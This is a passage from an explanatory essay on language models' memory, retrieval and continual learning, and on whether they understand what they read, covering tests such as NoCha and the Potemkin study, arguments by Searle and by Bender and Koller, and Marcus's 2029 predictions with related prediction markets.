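Storage is not a serious obstacle. The indexed Web would make about 2 trillion passages of 250 tokens each. If each passage's vector has 1,024 numbers and takes up 2 kilobytes, the vectors would need about 4,000 terabytes and the text another 2,000. A large company can afford that much storage, whereas a model that held the same text in its weights would need hundreds of trillions of parameters.

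In 2021, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind gave a model access to a store of 2 trillion tokens. The model predicted text about as well as GPT-3, though it had only one twenty-fifth as many parameters. In 2024, Rulin Shao and colleagues built an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens and found that performance kept improving as they enlarged it. On questions that depended mainly on knowledge, a small model with the store beat a larger one without it. Each store held less than 0.5% as much text as the indexed Web.

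Vector search may also have a mathematical limit. Orion Weller and colleagues (2025) showed that vectors of a fixed length cannot place every combination of documents at the top of the results. They estimated that with 4,096 numbers per document, an index could return any pair from about 250 million documents but would miss some pairs in a larger collection. Google's index has about a thousand times as many pages. The limit matters less than these figures suggest, because most pairs would never be the answer to a sensible question. But the researchers also built a simple test from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as who likes apples. The best vector searches struggled to find even a fifth of the right descriptions in their first 100 results. Ordinary keyword search did much better, and many practical systems combine the two.

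A model can also run the search itself, read the results and search again. DeepSeek compared this *agentic search* with a single round of retrieval on 869 questions. Agentic search won 62 percent of the comparisons, lost 18 percent and tied the rest, and it cost only slightly more. *SagaScale* (2026) reports that repeated searching also beat a single search for nearly all models on questions about novels. Giving a model the entire book worked better still when the model could handle a text that long, but most of the models tested could not.

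### Questions about a whole collection

Retrieval works badly when the answer depends on the collection as a whole. Suppose the historian asks what the town's residents complained about most. In the archive, 900 letters are about flooding and 400 are about noise from the mill. The letters about noise tend to begin "I wish to complain", while those about flooding have lines like "The water is in the kitchen again". A search for complaints returns ten letters about noise, so the model answers that residents complained most about noise.

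A better search engine would not solve this. Even ten relevant letters out of 1,300 are too few to count from, and they aren't a fair sample because the search engine selected them for their similarity to the question. To answer correctly, the system has to process all 10,000 letters.

A system could summarize a collection before anyone asks a question about it. In 2024, Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft had a model extract the people, places and events from a collection, group the related ones and write a summary of each group. To answer a broad question, the system drew a partial answer from each summary and then combined them. Another model rated these answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary retrieval in roughly three quarters of comparisons, on two collections of about a million tokens each. This is encouraging, but a comprehensive answer can still be wrong. Because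 the system writes the summaries before it receives the question, they may also leave out what a later reader wants to count.

The alternative is to reread everything for each new question. That is practical for the town's letters, which at 300 tokens each would fill three context windows of a million tokens. The indexed Web would fill 500 million such windows for every question.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

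If a model could add each new text to its weights as it read, it would not need to reread anything. But training on new text tends to damage what the model has already learned, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989, when they taught a small neural network one set of sums and then another, and it lost the first set.

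A model with only two parameters, a and b, can show why learning a new fact may damage an old one. Its output is a × x + b × y, and it starts with a = 1 and b = 1. It has learned one fact, that x = 1 and y = 1 should give 2. Suppose it must then learn that x = 1 and y = 0 should give 3. Because y is 0, changing b has no effect on the new answer, so training changes only a, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new fact right, but it gives 4 for the old inputs instead of 2.

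The model can store both facts if a is 3 and b is −1, but training on the new fact alone doesn't require b to change. If a developer mixes the old fact into the new training, the model finds values that fit both. Developers of large models do much the same when they add old text to new training runs. This works, but they have to keep the old text and pay to process some of it every time the model learns something new.

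### Attempts at continual learning in 2025 and 2026

*Continual learning* means adding lasting knowledge to a model after training without this damage. In SEAL (2025), a system built by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, a model reads a passage, writes notes on some of its implications and trains on them. Through trial and error, it learns what kind of notes help most. Without the passage in view, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 33 percent of questions about new passages before this training and 47 percent afterwards. Training on the passage alone hardly helped. But when the model studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. The method was also slow, since testing a single set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds.

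In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reduced how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. They gave the model a large bank of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. When the model learned a new fact, they changed only the slots that the fact used heavily and other text seldom used. After the model learned a set of trivia facts, its score on a different set of questions fell by 89 percent with ordinary training of all the parameters, 71 percent with a popular method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and 11 percent with the memory slots.

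This is a large improvement, but an 11 percent loss is still far too much for a system that must learn every day. If each new batch of facts did the same damage, only about 31 percent of the original score would remain after ten batches. The damage may well slow after the first batch, but the experiment's set of facts was also tiny compared with a library.

Other researchers train a model on a document while the model is reading it. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published one such method in December 2025. At 128,000 tokens, their model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention and predicted text about as well. It was much worse at recalling particular details because it had compressed the document into a limited number of weights. It also started afresh with each document, so it did not build up knowledge over time.

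In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT described a training method that uses two copies of a model. One copy gets a worked example in its context window, and the other learns to give the answers the first would give, but without the example. The model learned several skills in turn with little loss of earlier ones. The method needs a model that already learns well from examples in its context window, and it worked poorly with small models.

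All these experiments used small amounts of new material, or material that the model did not keep. No model absorbed anything close to a year's published books, so for now developers mostly add new information by training a new version or connecting the model to a search engine.

### A score of zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the inability to store new experiences as perhaps the most important gap in current AI. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides that into ten abilities that each count for 10 percent of the total. One of these is long-term memory storage, in which linking unrelated pieces of information counts for 4 percent of the total, remembering the substance of stories and events for 3 percent, and exact recall for 3 percent.

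One test gives the system a new 3,000-word short story. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, an examiner asks about the plot and the characters' motives. Other tests use a telephone number, a limerick, or a list of 10 to 20 words, of which the system should recall at least 90 percent. The examiner must start a new session, so the material is no longer in the context window, and switch off outside tools such as Internet search.

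GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10, although GPT-5's total was 57 percent and GPT-4's was 27 percent. They also tied at 4 out of 10 for retrieving what they had learned in training. They produced ideas and words quickly enough but lost all the marks for accuracy because they so often made things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to object that models can use long context windows and retrieval instead of a real memory. They call these substitutes "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. A long context takes a lot of computation, and they argue it won't be enough for tasks that build up over days or weeks. They think retrieval hides both how unreliable the knowledge in the weights is and the system's lack of any memory of its own experience. They suggest a real memory might be a small module whose weights keep changing as the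 system learns.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, agrees that models use context and retrieval to "fake persistence", but objects to giving all ten abilities equal weight. A system that scored 90 percent on speed and nothing on memory storage would still earn 9 points out of 100 for its speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could reach 90 percent overall with no memory storage and still be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with averages that do not let strengths make up for gaps. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the total to zero. That seems too harsh, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero though they clearly differ.

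Both models are now old, but in August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still presented their scores as its examples. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes current systems as superhuman at reading text and recalling information. But his example is that they know more languages than any human, which is knowledge from training, while the storage tests measure what a system learns afterwards. Many assistants now save notes about a user and put them into the context window of the next conversation. A newer system's score on the storage tests would therefore depend partly on whether the examiner counts such notes as part of the system. With its notes, an assistant could easily pass the telephone-number test, but an examiner who treats them as an outside tool would switch them off and give it zero.

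### Whether looking something up counts as remembering

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for counting outside stores as memory in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address and goes there. Inga, who has a normal memory, does the same by recalling the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he knew where the museum was even before he looked up the address. He always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts its contents. He also wrote the information down because he had accepted it earlier, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this is essential.

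By these standards, an assistant that keeps reliable notes on everything it reads can fairly be said to remember it. The case is weaker for a model that searches the open Web, because it may never have processed the page before and has no particular basis for relying on it. Kurzweil would probably have counted a store of documents as memory. His 1999 statement that computers remember billions of facts perfectly described ordinary digital storage, and an index of books is much closer to that than a set of weights that retains some books and garbles others.

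The case against relying on external memory is that people do more with memories than answer questions about them. For example, a doctor may once have read about a patient whose heart drug reacted badly with liquorice. Years later, a patient with a strange heartbeat mentions liking liquorice sweets, and the doctor makes the connection. Someone with a perfect medical library could find the same report in seconds, but only after suspecting that the sweets mattered. A model with a search tool has much the same limitation. It may search for the heartbeat, the drug and the patient's diet, and with enough searches it will sometimes find the report by chance, but it has to generate the right query first.

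Looking things up is therefore a good substitute for memory when somebody asks a definite question and a passage contains the answer. It is then usually better than relying on the weights, because it returns the exact words and a reader can check them. It works poorly when the system has to notice a connection that nobody asked about. A forecast that machines will *remember* all human writing could reasonably mean that they will answer such questions or that they will notice such connections, and they are much closer to doing the first.

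## Whether models understand what they read

The doctor who connects a strange heartbeat with liquorice sweets infers something that isn't written on any page. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argue that nearly all reading depends on such inferences, because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. They make this case with a children's story in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI* (2019).

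### What a children's story leaves out

In Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy*, nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has lost one with fifteen hundred dollars in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says with relief that the boy hasn't stolen any.

Marcus and Davis ask why Thompson slapped his pocket, whether he knew before Almanzo spoke that his wallet was missing, and whether all the money was still there. People find these questions easy, though the story answers none of them directly. To answer the first, a reader has to infer that Thompson believed the wallet was in his pocket, that Almanzo's question made him doubt it, and that he slapped the pocket to check. The reader also has to know where people keep wallets, how they react when they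 may have lost a lot of money, and what a hand can feel through cloth. The story requires keeping track of what a character believes, whereas Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen required only knowing the sizes of objects.

Marcus and Davis argued that a reader builds a "cognitive model" of the people, objects and events in a story, then uses it to answer questions, summarise or translate. They thought the neural networks of the time couldn't build one. In November 2018 they asked one of the best question-answering systems available four simpler questions about the wallet story. It got two right, and it wrongly named Thompson as the person who found the wallet. They thought it pointless even to ask such a system what would have happened if Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket. They concluded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would not solve the problem.

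They also tried Talk to Books, Kurzweil's tool at Google, which ran a vector search over the sentences of 100,000 books. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the top twenty answers named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", only two did, and when they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. The tool couldn't list the seven Horcruxes, the objects in which Harry Potter's enemy hides parts of his soul, perhaps because no book in the collection lists them in one place.

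Some of these questions were a little unfair, because in the World Economic Forum's article Kurzweil recommends the tool for exploring ideas, not as a replacement for keyword search. But he also credits it with understanding natural language, and a reader who understood the question would still find Judas after two changes in wording.

Marcus and Davis were too pessimistic about what deep learning could do with short passages. They describe Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to, as one of the most challenging tests available. In "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer", "she" is the aunt. If the sentence ends with "she didn't get an answer", "she" is Elsie. Davis had helped collect these sentences because they seemed to require background knowledge. By the end of 2019, language models with extra training on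 similar sentences were identifying the right person or thing more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Davis and Marcus later helped write the paper *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

The leading models of 2026 can also answer the wallet questions, including the one about the bulge. As with Bar-Hillel's pen, this alone is weak evidence, because the story and questions have been in print for years. An examiner can avoid this problem by changing the story. If a robber had taken the wallet at knifepoint, for example, Thompson would have known it was gone before Almanzo spoke. Models usually handle such changes in a short passage, so researchers have turned to longer texts.

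### Novels too new to have been memorised

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called NoCha ("a novel challenge"). It covers 67 novels, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024, so the models of the time were unlikely to know much about them from training. People who had read a novel wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed as little as possible. The model received the whole book, on average about 127,000 tokens, and one claim, and had to decide whether the claim was true.

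NoCha's website gives an example pair of claims about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning. Matching words does little to tell the claims apart because their wording is nearly the same.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Guessing at random would give

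1/2 × 1/2 = 25 percent

and calling every claim true would give zero. If the researchers had scored the claims separately, a model that called everything true would have got half of them right.

To check the claims, the researchers hired new readers of six of the books. Counting each claim separately, these readers agreed with the intended label for 148 of 152, or 97.4 percent. If the claims formed 76 pairs and each of the four disagreements fell in a different pair, the readers would have got about 95 percent of the pairs right.

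GPT-4o scored highest when the test came out in June 2024, getting 55.8 percent of pairs right. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1 percent, and no open model beat random guessing. The models did not all attempt the same pairs, because some books were too long for some context windows and Gemini rejected others. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models attempted, GPT-4o scored 58.2 percent.

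For 121 of the pairs, readers judged how much of the book someone would need to decide. One or two sentences were enough for 12 percent of these pairs, 40 percent needed a longer passage, and 48 percent needed reasoning about the whole book. On average, the commercial models judged 59.8 percent of the pairs that depended on a sentence or two correctly, and 41.6 percent of those that depended on the whole book. Even the higher figure is poor for models that can find a planted sentence nearly every time. A planted sentence is easy to find because it usually has nothing to do with the text around it, while the sentence that matters in a novel is about the same people and places as thousands of others.

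In another experiment, GPT-4o judged the claims using only 50 excerpts selected by keyword search, which made up at most 39 percent of a book. It scored 51.0 percent on the shared pairs, only about seven points lower than with the entire novel. Since nearly half the pairs in the sample required the whole book, GPT-4o probably made little use of most of the novel when it had the full text.

The models did worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds, where general knowledge helps least. They also often gave a wrong explanation for a correct label. The score of 55.8 percent therefore probably overstates how often GPT-4o understood the point in question.

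The 2024 scores are for models that developers have since replaced. A model trained in 2026 may have learned from a 2023 novel, or at least from its reviews, so the test needs a steady supply of new books. According to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. The team also keeps most of the claims private so that developers can't train on them.

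Later work suggests that the open models failed partly because they had not been trained enough on the task. In 2025, Chau Minh Pham and colleagues trained a small open model on about 19,000 machine-written claims about books, and its score on similar claims rose from 28 to 76 percent.

*SagaScale* tests newer models on longer books, which average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. In January 2026, most of the 12 leading models it tested still struggled, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. But its software wrote the questions using outside sources such as Wikipedia pages, so many of the plots were already on the Web. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reproduce three quarters of a Harry Potter novel from memory, may already have memorized some of these books. SagaScale is therefore weaker evidence than NoCha that a model has understood the book in its context window.

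True-or-false claims also leave out much of what a reader does with a novel. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares summaries of novels by models and by people, and traces how each summary maps onto the book's text. The models' summaries differed systematically from the human ones, both in style and in how they mapped onto the text. This suggests that models share a bias about what matters in a story, which a test made of separate facts would not detect. It doesn't establish that the models misunderstood anything, because two good readers may also emphasise different chapters.

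### Interpretation as well as plot

Researchers have also tested literary interpretation, though less often. *NarraBench* (2025) reports that general tests of narrative understanding are scarce and that most use multiple-choice questions, which many researchers now consider an unreliable measure of comprehension. *KRISTEVA* (2025) uses 1,331 multiple-choice questions from college exam material to test close reading, the study of how a writer's particular words and images produce an effect.

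Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, tested understanding without multiple choice. They removed quotations from passages of published criticism and gave a model each passage along with the whole novel it had quoted. The model had to find the missing quotation, which required working out what the critic was arguing and which sentences in the novel would support it. The researchers could check the answer automatically.

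On 40 of these passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right quotation 25 times (62.5 percent) and a human expert 22 times (55 percent). The expert was one of the researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had already read the novels. She took an average of 12 minutes per passage, while the model took 45 seconds. A difference of three answers between one model and one person is too small to show which reads better, but the result puts the model at about the level of a trained reader on this task. The best open model, DeepSeek-R1, found the right quotation for 29.1 percent of the full set of 292 passages.

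A critic of *The Scarlet Letter* describes the villain, Roger Chillingworth, as a figure of melodrama. Gemini, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a description of his uneven shoulders. The expert also considered those sentences but correctly chose a passage in which horror writhes across his face like a snake, because it was more melodramatic. In another case, the expert and Gemini chose the same "wrong" sentence from *Frankenstein*, and both gave good reasons for it. Some errors are reasonable alternatives, so 100 percent isn't a realistic target.

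The test's main weakness is that all its novels are well-known classics. The researchers removed passages that gave the answer away, but a model may still have memorised the novel, the criticism or both. Nobody can run quite the same test on a novel published last month, because critics have not yet written about it.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Someone who can explain what a metaphor is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams rely on connections like this, and that they may not hold for models.

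They point out that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, a student might believe that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. This student will give the wrong definition and will also write haikus that are wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a question or two to discover the mistake. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into right or wrong, and let f* be the correct interpretation. The researchers call a smallest set of questions S a *keystone* if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

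f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it correctly answers a set of questions that a person could only get right by understanding the concept, but gets some other questions about it wrong. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to decide whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example, and to edit one so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards acknowledged that it didn't.

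| Model | Wrong when judging examples (%) | Wrong when producing one (%) | Wrong when editing one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven models | 28 | 40 | 40 |

Guessing would give 50 percent in the first column, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the figures in that column to make a rate of 1 mean no better than chance. They report an overall rate of 0.55.

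The most important objection in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an article on the forum LessWrong, is that the researchers never gave the same tasks to people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but students often memorise a definition they can't apply. The article also calls the doubling misleading and halves every rate to undo it, but the researchers doubled only the rates for judging examples, so the figures of 40 percent for producing and editing examples stand. Even with its lower figures, the article concedes that people would probably make fewer such mistakes than the models did.

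The lack of a human comparison is a serious flaw, and some of the answer key is debatable. The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts may reasonably disagree about those. But the researchers did answer one obvious objection, that a single definition is too little to establish understanding even in a person. When they also required a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

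They also tested whether models are consistent. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged what it had written in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, did so only about 2 percent. Longer reasoning seems to make a model much more consistent. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better at producing examples than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, and was worse at editing them.

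In a second, automated procedure, a model wrote new questions related to exam questions it had already answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. The grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this figure as a minimum estimate of misunderstanding, since a model may also mark its own mistakes as correct. Calling it a minimum seems too strong, because a grader can understand a concept and still make a mistake about something else in the question.

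All these models are now old, and none of the rates should be applied to the models of 2026. The researchers published their questions and answers, so a retest would be fairly easy. The most informative retest would use the same tasks with both the newest models and people who can define the concepts.

### Searle's Chinese room

Some philosophers would not accept even perfect scores as proof that a model understands what it reads. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the American philosopher John Searle, makes the best-known argument for this view. It discusses programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burned one and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't say so. This is the kind of inference that Marcus and Davis ask for.

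Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but an English rulebook tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the characters people pass in. The people outside are sending him stories and questions, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program does nothing he isn't doing, so he concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding.

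Defenders of the systems reply argue that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper he uses for his working. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a brain may understand a sentence that no single neuron understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the working in his head. He would then be the entire system and still not know what a single character meant. Defenders of the reply think this doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, because his brain would be running a second system, which might understand Chinese without Searle knowing it.

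The scenario also makes the program look much simpler than it would have to be, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others have argued. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, with about two calculations per parameter. If Searle did one calculation a second without stopping, he would take about 3,000 years to produce one token. Most people's confidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes from picturing a man with a few boxes of cards, and it's not clear that this intuition is reliable for a process so much larger and slower.

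The argument depends on the premise that following rules about the shapes of symbols can never be enough to give the symbols meaning. The story of the room illustrates this premise but does not prove it to someone who accepts the systems reply. No reading test can help settle the matter, because Searle grants from the start that the room answers every question correctly. He thought a machine could understand, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine. In his view it would need the same causal powers as a brain, but he gave no way to find out whether something has them.

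### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the connection between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate, and such a model receives the words without that connection.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies so well that it cuts the cable and answers A itself. A doesn't notice at first, because most of the conversation is small talk. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and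 asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model, and its suggestions were useless. Current models can suggest several sensible things to do with the sticks, so the argument has been a poor prediction of behaviour. But the octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas a language model has learned from trillions of tokens, including advice about bears. Many current models also train on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so the argument, which concerns learning from text alone, does not strictly cover them.

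The argument combines a definition of meaning with the factual premise that text contains too little information about the world for a learner to work out what the words connect to. Experiments can provide evidence for or against this premise. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues examined models trained only on text and found that their internal representations of colour words partly matched the way people perceive the colours. Since the models had only text to learn from, the match must have come from the way people write about colours.

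Bender and Koller could reply that a pattern of relations between words doesn't determine what the words refer to. This is the problem of the figs and the barley in Linear A, where the two might be interchangeable on three short lists. More text makes the problem easier, because figs and barley appear in different contexts across a million recipes, farm reports and Bible stories. We don't know whether enough text would ever remove all such ambiguity. If someone insists that meaning requires direct contact with the things words refer to, no experiment on a text-only model can change the answer.

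### Meaning as role, and models of the world

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the definition itself in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that most of a concept's meaning is how it relates to other concepts and what follows from it. People understand "unicorn" although the word refers to nothing. Someone who understands "grandmother" knows that a grandmother is a woman, has had a child and is older than her grandchildren, and a model could learn all of this from text.

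Experiments can't establish the philosophical premise that meaning consists of such a role, but anyone who accepts it can test whether a given model has the right roles. The results of Mancoridis and colleagues are more awkward for this view than for Searle's. A model that defines slant rhyme correctly and then rejects its own examples has not connected the concept with its consequences. On Searle's view, the model wouldn't understand slant rhyme even if it made no mistakes.

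Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that even reference may not require contact with the world. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still referred to elms, because other people in his community could identify them. If words can refer in this way, a model that learned "elm" from people's writing might refer to elms too. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, and it's hard to think of a test for that.

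Other researchers have looked inside language models for the cognitive models that Marcus and Davis thought were missing. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave language models short texts in which objects change, such as a beaker that someone fills and then empties. They trained a *probe*, a simple program that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to identify the state of each object. The probe was often right, even when the text didn't directly describe the object's final state.

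A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so changing the internal numbers is a better test. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could recover which squares held black or white discs. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to change a disc's colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network had built something like a board and was using it.

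Such models of the world can also be badly wrong without affecting ordinary performance. In 2024, researchers including Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the Potemkin study, trained a network on taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

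These experiments can settle whether a language model keeps track of the things a text describes, and how accurately. At least for simple situations, they rebut Marcus and Davis's claim that a deep learning system can't build a cognitive model. Concluding that the language model understands the text requires the further premise that using an accurate model of a situation amounts to understanding a description of it. Marcus and Davis come close to accepting this premise, since they think readers build such models. Searle would object that the Othello network is only manipulating more symbols.

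### Which definitions allow a date

A forecast can have a deadline if it defines understanding by behaviour. For example, it might predict that by the end of 2029 a model will score within two percentage points of human readers on 1,000 NoCha-style pairs about 100 novels published after its training ended. This test would be affordable, since NoCha's 1,001 pairs cost $3,330. For a model with a true score of 95 percent, the sampling error would be a little over one percentage point if the pairs were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because pairs about the same novel are not. Examiners could add questions about interpretation and have several readers agree on which answers are acceptable. Marcus himself has proposed dated tests that include questions about novels.

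Forecasters could also predict a date for understanding defined by conceptual roles or internal models, if they chose the concepts and the required accuracy in advance. Such a forecast would be harder to judge, because outsiders can't examine the internal numbers of most commercial models.

Under Bender and Koller's definition, a system that learns from text alone would never qualify as understanding what it reads, however good it became. A system with cameras or a body might qualify, but a forecaster would have to specify how much contact with the world is enough before giving a date. Under Searle's definition, no improvement in a program's reading can make the forecast come true, by 2029 or any later date.

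A forecaster who predicts that machines will *understand* all human writing needs to define that word before anyone can discuss the year. Kurzweil did not define it in 1999, but he accepted the Turing test for a related prediction, so he probably meant understanding as judged by behaviour.

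## Bets, surveys and markets that are still open

Several forecasts due between 2027 and 2029 use behaviour as the test of understanding. Unlike Dostert's and Lenat's forecasts, they have named judges or money at stake. The most specific ones about reading come from Gary Marcus, who expects the machines to fail.

### Marcus's predictions for 2029

In 2022, Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive. "AGI" is too vague to bet on, so Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, adapted from a list he had just written with Ernest Davis:

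1. watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
2. read a novel and "reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc."
3. work as a competent cook in any kitchen
4. "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a user who isn't an expert
5. turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check

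The answers about the novel would have to go beyond the literal text, as with the questions about Mr. Thompson's wallet. Gluing together code from existing libraries would not count as writing a program.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks. Within about a week of the offer, the stake rose to $500,000 as the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others matched it, but Musk had not replied by then. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three.

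The three-out-of-five rule suits a bet about general intelligence but makes it a poor test of reading. A system could answer every question about every novel and write perfect code, and Marcus would still win if it couldn't follow a film, cook or convert proofs. The predictions about novels and code are more useful when judged separately, though neither defines "reliably", so one judge might accept 90 percent of answers correct while another might require 99.

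### How the markets changed the wording

Manifold is a website where people trade on future events, mostly with play money. A "yes" share pays 100 units if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 96 implies roughly a 96 percent chance. Manifold's market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* uses Marcus's wording, but the market's creator will judge the result. The creator also set the deadline at the end of 2029, because "in 2029" could mean the start of the year.

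The market's creator plans to choose a novel published after the model's training, put the whole book in the prompt and ask questions about it. Because the novel is new, the model can't use answers memorised from study guides, and because the text is in the prompt, it doesn't have to remember the book. In April 2025, the market's probability of "yes" was 96 percent.

One trader on Manifold doubted that models could understand even a very short story. In it, a man walks past a mental hospital every morning and hears the patients behind the fence chanting "10". One day he looks through a hole in the fence, and a stick pokes him in the eye. As he walks off, the patients are chanting "11". ChatGPT called the chant random, repetitive behaviour. By early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 could explain that the patients were counting the people they had poked. The joke is old, so R1 may have learned the answer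 in training.

The 96 percent figure is only a rough estimate, because traders have little reason to push the price higher. In April 2025, a trader who was certain of "yes" could pay 96 units and receive 100 at the end of 2029, a gain of about 4 percent in more than four and a half years. A "yes" does seem very likely. Models struggled with NoCha in 2024, but they have improved since then, and the market's questions need not be as hard. Marcus might still disagree with the market creator's verdict if he expects more reliability than the creator does.

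Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* differs even more from the original. Its creator thinks "bug-free" is silly and impossible to test, and will accept at least 10,000 lines with no more bugs than a human programmer's version. The program may use libraries as often as programmers normally do. The AI only has to handle typical projects, such as a website, and can fail at highly secure code. The market stood at 80 percent in July 2025.

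These changes make the test far easier. Suppose a careful programmer leaves one bug in every 1,000 lines on average, and the bugs occur independently. A program of 10,000 lines then has ten bugs on average, and the chance that it has none is

e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. For a 90 percent chance of a bug-free program, the programmer could leave only one bug in about 95,000 lines. An AI as good as this programmer would therefore satisfy the market, while Marcus's own prediction would also come true.

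One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used the same length as Marcus, saying that a model able to write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code could rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks.

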